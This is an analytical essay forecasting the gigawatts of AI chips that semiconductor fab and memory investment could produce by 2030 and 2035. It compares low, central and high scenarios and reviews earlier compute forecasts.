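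Memory capacity also has to shift from consumer devices to AI. For each Rubin accelerator, a rack needs 288 gigabytes of HBM and 512 to 768 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM for the Vera processors. Because HBM needs more wafers per gigabyte, making this memory takes as much capacity as making 1,376 to 1,920 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. The table applies these figures to the declines in consumer device sales that Chiam and colleagues considered.

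| Fall in consumer device shipments | DRAM freed (share of 2026 demand) | AI chips it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 2–3 gigawatts |
| 25% | 7% | 5–7 gigawatts |
| 50% | 14% | 10–14 gigawatts |

Chiam and colleagues expected a fall of 10% to 15% and thought memory makers had already planned for it. Consumer shipments would have to fall by about a third to match eight gigawatts of phone logic, unless new DRAM plants made up the difference.

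### Three paths to 2030 and 2035

The central path uses SEMI's forecasts for 300 mm equipment and construction: about $197 billion in 2026, $236 billion in 2027 and $262 billion in 2028. For 2025 it assumes $150 billion, because TSMC, Samsung, SK hynix and Intel together planned or spent about $104 billion that year. With a two-year delay, these four years of spending determine output in 2030:

$845 billion × 0.40 ÷ $8 billion = 42 gigawatts

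20 + 8 + 42 = 70 gigawatts a year

Spending on this path is about $305 billion in 2029, which is SEMI's equipment forecast plus a quarter of the total for buildings. Spending then grows by 10% a year.

In the low path, spending drops to $200 billion in 2029 and stays there, and plants that have not yet opened are delayed by a year. In the high path, spending reaches $300 billion in 2027 and $400 billion in 2028, then grows by 25% a year. Both paths take their capital costs per gigawatt from the earlier estimates. The $10 billion figure is about the total if either logic or DRAM plants cost the high rate, and the $6.5 billion figure uses the lower count of logic wafers.

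| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on 300 mm fabs, 2025–2028 | $0.85 trillion | $0.85 trillion | $1.05 trillion |
| Spending on 300 mm fabs, 2029–2033 | $1.0 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $4.1 trillion |
| Share that adds AI capacity | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Capital cost of a gigawatt a year | $10 billion | $8 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Slip in opening dates | 1 year | none | none |
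| Output moved from phones and PCs | 3 gigawatts | 8 gigawatts | 14 gigawatts |
| **Output in 2030** | **38 gigawatts** | **70 gigawatts** | **115 gigawatts** |
| **Output in 2035** | **64 gigawatts** | **160 gigawatts** | **375 gigawatts** |

Only the last figure needs a cap, set by the supply of EUV scanners. Spending in the high path would pay for about 430 gigawatts a year by 2035. If ASML made 110 scanners a year from 2028, it would have delivered about 1,250 by the end of 2034. If AI chips took three quarters of the scanners' time and each gigawatt a year needed 2.5 scanners, which matches the lower wafer count, the scanners could support at most 375 gigawatts a year.

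Memory gives a tighter check on 2030. The 42 gigawatts from new plants in the central path need about 0.6 million wafer starts per month (WSPM) of DRAM, slightly less than the 0.7 million that projects with reported capacities should add by 2030. The high path needs 1.1 million, so other new fabs would have to supply the remaining 0.4 million, and most of it would have to go to AI.

The next table changes one assumption in the central path at a time, before any cap.

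| Assumption changed | Output in 2030 (gigawatts a year) | Output in 2035 (gigawatts a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Share that adds AI capacity, 25–50% | 54–81 | 113–197 |
| Capital cost, $10 billion–6.5 billion | 62–80 | 136–195 |
| Plants slip by a year | 57 | 141 |
| Output moved from phones and PCs, 3–14 gigawatts | 65–76 | 158–169 |
| Spending, low–high path | 70–80 | 120–286 |

The forecast for 2030 depends most on the share of spending that goes to AI. Future growth in spending hardly affects it, because by 2028 companies will have paid for most of the plants operating in 2030. For 2035, spending growth matters more than any other assumption. Forecasting 2030 therefore requires studying which plants are under construction and what they will make, while forecasting 2035 requires predicting demand for AI.

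Demand also depends on whether buyers can pay for the data centres. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the central path requires $3.5 trillion of data centres in 2030, about 3% of today's world output, and $8 trillion in 2035. The high path requires $19 trillion in 2035, or 16% of today's output. In an economy of today's size, buyers' funds would limit AI compute before the supply of scanners did.

The last step converts power to computing. A gigawatt can power about 360,000 Rubin accelerators, each roughly equal to four of Nvidia's H100 chips in 16-bit arithmetic, so a gigawatt of Rubins equals about 1.4 million H100s. If chips did not improve further, 70 gigawatts of new chips in 2030 would equal about 100 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024, found that the efficiency of AI chips was doubling every three years. At that rate, 70 gigawatts would equal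 about 250 million H100s.

This assumption changes the result by a factor of 2.5, as much as moving from the low path nearly to the high one. It is hard to settle because Rubin's gain in performance per watt was large in 4-bit arithmetic but close to zero in 16-bit.

All these figures are for chips made in one year. The stock of working chips is larger, because a chip lasts several years. In the central path, the chips made from 2026 to 2030 would fill roughly 220 gigawatts of racks, more than two fifths of the average power the United States generates.

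### Making fast growth expensive instead of impossible

Economists who model AI growth often replace delays and ceilings with a rising price. *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI that simulates how AI automation affects the world economy, has no separate price for a chip plant. Investment buys computing capacity directly, and each unit costs more the faster the total grows:

investment = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × [(a × i × H ÷ Q + 1)^χ − 1]

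Q is the existing stock of compute, in operations a year. H is the number of operations a year that a dollar of hardware provides, and i is what the year's new hardware would cost at normal prices. The timescale a determines how quickly the stock can grow before costs rise sharply, and the exponent χ determines how steeply they rise.

By default χ is 4, with a range of 3 to 5, and a is two years, with a range of one to four. The two-year figure comes from a study of 635 fab projects between 1990 and 2020. On average, these projects took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region. The exponent χ is a judgement. The model uses 2 for ordinary capital, and Epoch AI chose a higher value here because it assumed that the chip supply chain was much harder to expand. Investment starts at $200 billion a year, and 30% of the stock wears out or fails each year.

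Buyers pay a multiple of the normal price equal to the investment divided by i. The table shows this multiple for several rates of growth, net of replacing the 30% that is lost.

| Change in compute stock over a year | χ = 3 | χ = 4 (default) | χ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Grows by half | 3.5 | 7.0 | 15 |
| Doubles | 5.9 | 16 | 46 |
| Triples | 13 | 53 | 239 |

With GATE's default settings, doubling the world's compute in a year costs 16 times the normal price per unit. The stock of AI compute has been roughly doubling every year, but recent buyers have paid far less than that. At $50 billion per gigawatt, they pay about $35,000 for compute equal to one H100, including the data centre. GATE uses $30,000 to $40,000 as the normal price of an H100 alone.

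The default curve therefore looks too steep for the growth of the past few years, when chipmakers could still move wafers from other products. It may fit the next few years better. Chiam and colleagues reported in March 2026 that rents were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old, because everything else was already under contract.

GATE also models supply limits with a price curve rather than a construction delay, so a large enough investment can always produce more compute at once. In reality, no payment made in 2026 could open a new 3 nm fab in 2027, so GATE is better suited to comparing decades than to predicting output in a particular year.

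### Earlier forecasts and their record

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave 51% odds that the world would make enough wafers for transformative AI by 2043, which they defined as AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Because nobody knew how much computing such AI would need, they treated seven levels of demand as equally likely, guessed the odds that chipmakers could meet each one, and averaged the results. They didn't estimate what the chip plants would cost. Allowing for power plants as well lowered the odds to 46%.

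The table converts the yearly wafers at each level into gigawatts, using Patel's count of 3 nm wafers.

| AI wafers needed per year | Approximate gigawatts a year | Odds given in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20,000 | under 0.4 | 99% |
| 20,000 | 0.4 | 99% |
| 200,000 | 4 | 90% |
| 2 million | 36 | 50% |
| 20 million | 360 | 10% |
| 200 million | 3,600 | 5% |
| Over 200 million | over 3,600 | 2% |

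AI chips already used about 400,000 advanced wafers in 2025, twice the third level. The central path passes 36 gigawatts a year in 2028, which would reach the fourth level, one that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave at most an even chance of being reached by the late 2030s. Raising the probabilities of reaching the third and fourth levels to 99% would lift the average only to 59%. Most of the doubt comes from the levels at 20 million wafers and above, and events since 2023 provide little evidence about those.

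Epoch AI's 2024 study used TSMC's history, rather than the price of a plant, to relate spending to capacity. TSMC's capital spending grew by 15% a year from 2014 to 2023, and its wafer capacity grew by 8% a year. If the same ratio held, spending growth of 50% a year would increase capacity by about 27% a year. Epoch AI projected that leading-edge wafer production would grow by 5% to 20% a year, with about a fifth of the wafers going to data-centre chips. It expected chip output to grow by 30% to 100% a year, limited by packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

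The ratio has worked well. TSMC's spending is rising by about half in 2026, and the company has been expanding its 3 nm and 5 nm capacity by 25% a year. CoWoS capacity has grown by about 80% a year, also within the expected range. The assumption that AI would take a fifth of leading-edge wafers has been less accurate, at least at 3 nm, where AI's share was on course to reach almost 60% by 2026. The study also considered a case in which data-centre chips took all of TSMC's advanced capacity, and found that this could increase available computing tenfold.

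Its median forecast was that by 2030 there would be enough capacity for 100 million H100 equivalents for training, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The central path produces about 100 million H100 equivalents in total by 2028, but companies would use only some of them for training.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws on this work to conclude that, if investment continues, chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030. This is a weaker claim than a forecast of total output, because a single company can train larger models for a while by taking a bigger share of the world's data-centre AI chips. One company owns an estimated 10% to 40% of them at any time.

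Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did price the plants in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of his 2024 series Situational Awareness. He put a TSMC site with a capacity of 100,000 wafer starts per month at about $20 billion. He estimated that AI would need dozens of these sites and that the total could pass $1 trillion with memory, packaging and networking. His price per wafer of monthly capacity is almost the same as in TSMC's initial budget for its 5 nm plant in Tainan. At the central rate for 2 nm, the same capacity would cost $80 billion, so three dozen sites would cost $2.9 trillion before any memory or packaging.

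The essay assumed that AI investment would double every year. The table converts its figures at $50 billion per gigawatt.

| Year | AI investment | Share of TSMC's leading-edge wafers | Implied gigawatts | Central path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $500 billion | about 25% | 10 | 20 |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | about 100% | 40 | 45 |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | four times 2024 capacity | 160 | 70 |

The 2026 forecast was too low, because the four largest cloud companies alone plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion, though not all of it on AI. The 2028 forecast still looks reasonable. The 2030 forecast requires output to quadruple in two years, and the fabs now under construction can't support that.

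Aschenbrenner also expected power to be a tighter limit than chips. Chiam and colleagues found the opposite in early 2026, when cloud companies could not get enough chips. But he also named TSMC's reluctance to build as perhaps the biggest obstacle, and that claim has proved more accurate. Philipp Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of the essay's predictions, judges it more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

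*Compute Forecast* (Dean, April 2025) provides the hardware estimates for AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Based on the growth of packaging and HBM, Dean estimated that there would be 65% more AI chips each year through 2027. Dean thought wafers were "very unlikely" to be a bottleneck, because AI would need at most about 40% of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm capacity by then.

The overall numbers have been fairly accurate. Dean expected AI data centres to need 29 gigawatts in 2026 and 62 in 2027. That increase of 33 gigawatts is close to the central path's 2027 chip output of about 31 gigawatts. Spending is running ahead of the $600 billion forecast for 2026. The claim about wafers proved wrong within a year at 3 nm, the process most new AI chips were moving to. Dean also expected Rubin to be 2.4 times as fast as the previous generation in 16-bit arithmetic, but the actual figure is about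 1.6.

Dean foresaw that wafers would matter later, and expected growth in chip production to slow to 25% a year after 2027. Output in the central path grows by about 25% in both 2029 and 2030.

Later in 2025, Dean and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came closest to dismissing plant cost. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* describes a "fab capex overhang", in which Nvidia's earnings in 2025 could have paid for all of TSMC's capital spending over the previous three years. They worried more about planning. If cloud companies plan for growth of 30% a year and then want 40%, they will be 20 gigawatts short in 2030. In Dean and Patel's faster scenario, a leading company adds a gigawatt a week in 2036. In the slower one, investment crashes around 2029 and then recovers at 5% a year.

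Forecasts from within the chip industry have instead been too low. Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough* found that a public forecast from late 2023 put 2024 memory sales at about $130 billion, but they reached $165 billion. Another, from 2024, put 2026 sales at $214 billion, but by the first quarter of that year SK hynix alone was selling at a rate of about $140 billion a year. Both forecasts treated the rise in memory sales as an ordinary recovery that would soon level off. SEMI has similarly had to raise its spending forecasts, which is a reason to take the high path seriously.

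### Recognising a bad forecast

A forecast needs a date as well as a spending total. SpaceX and Tesla have given no year for reaching a terawatt, and spending $8 trillion over ten years implies a very different industry from spending it over 30. It also has to be clear whether the date is for announcing a plant, finishing its building or reaching full output, since these can happen in three different years.

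A spending figure is just as hard to use without a stated capacity. The same $100 billion could pay for 12.5 gigawatts of yearly output, five gigawatts if it is ordinary fab spending, or none if it replaces worn tools. A careful forecaster asks how many wafers the plant will start per month and of what kind, and checks for the memory that has to go with the logic.

The easiest way to test a forecast for the next four years or so is to count plants. It makes sense to start with memory, because the DRAM projects with reported capacities would support only about 50 more gigawatts a year by 2030. Anyone who forecasts 150 gigawatts a year for 2030 should be able to name another 1.1 million wafer starts per month of DRAM capacity, about three times that of the first Yongin fab, and show that builders have already started on most of it.
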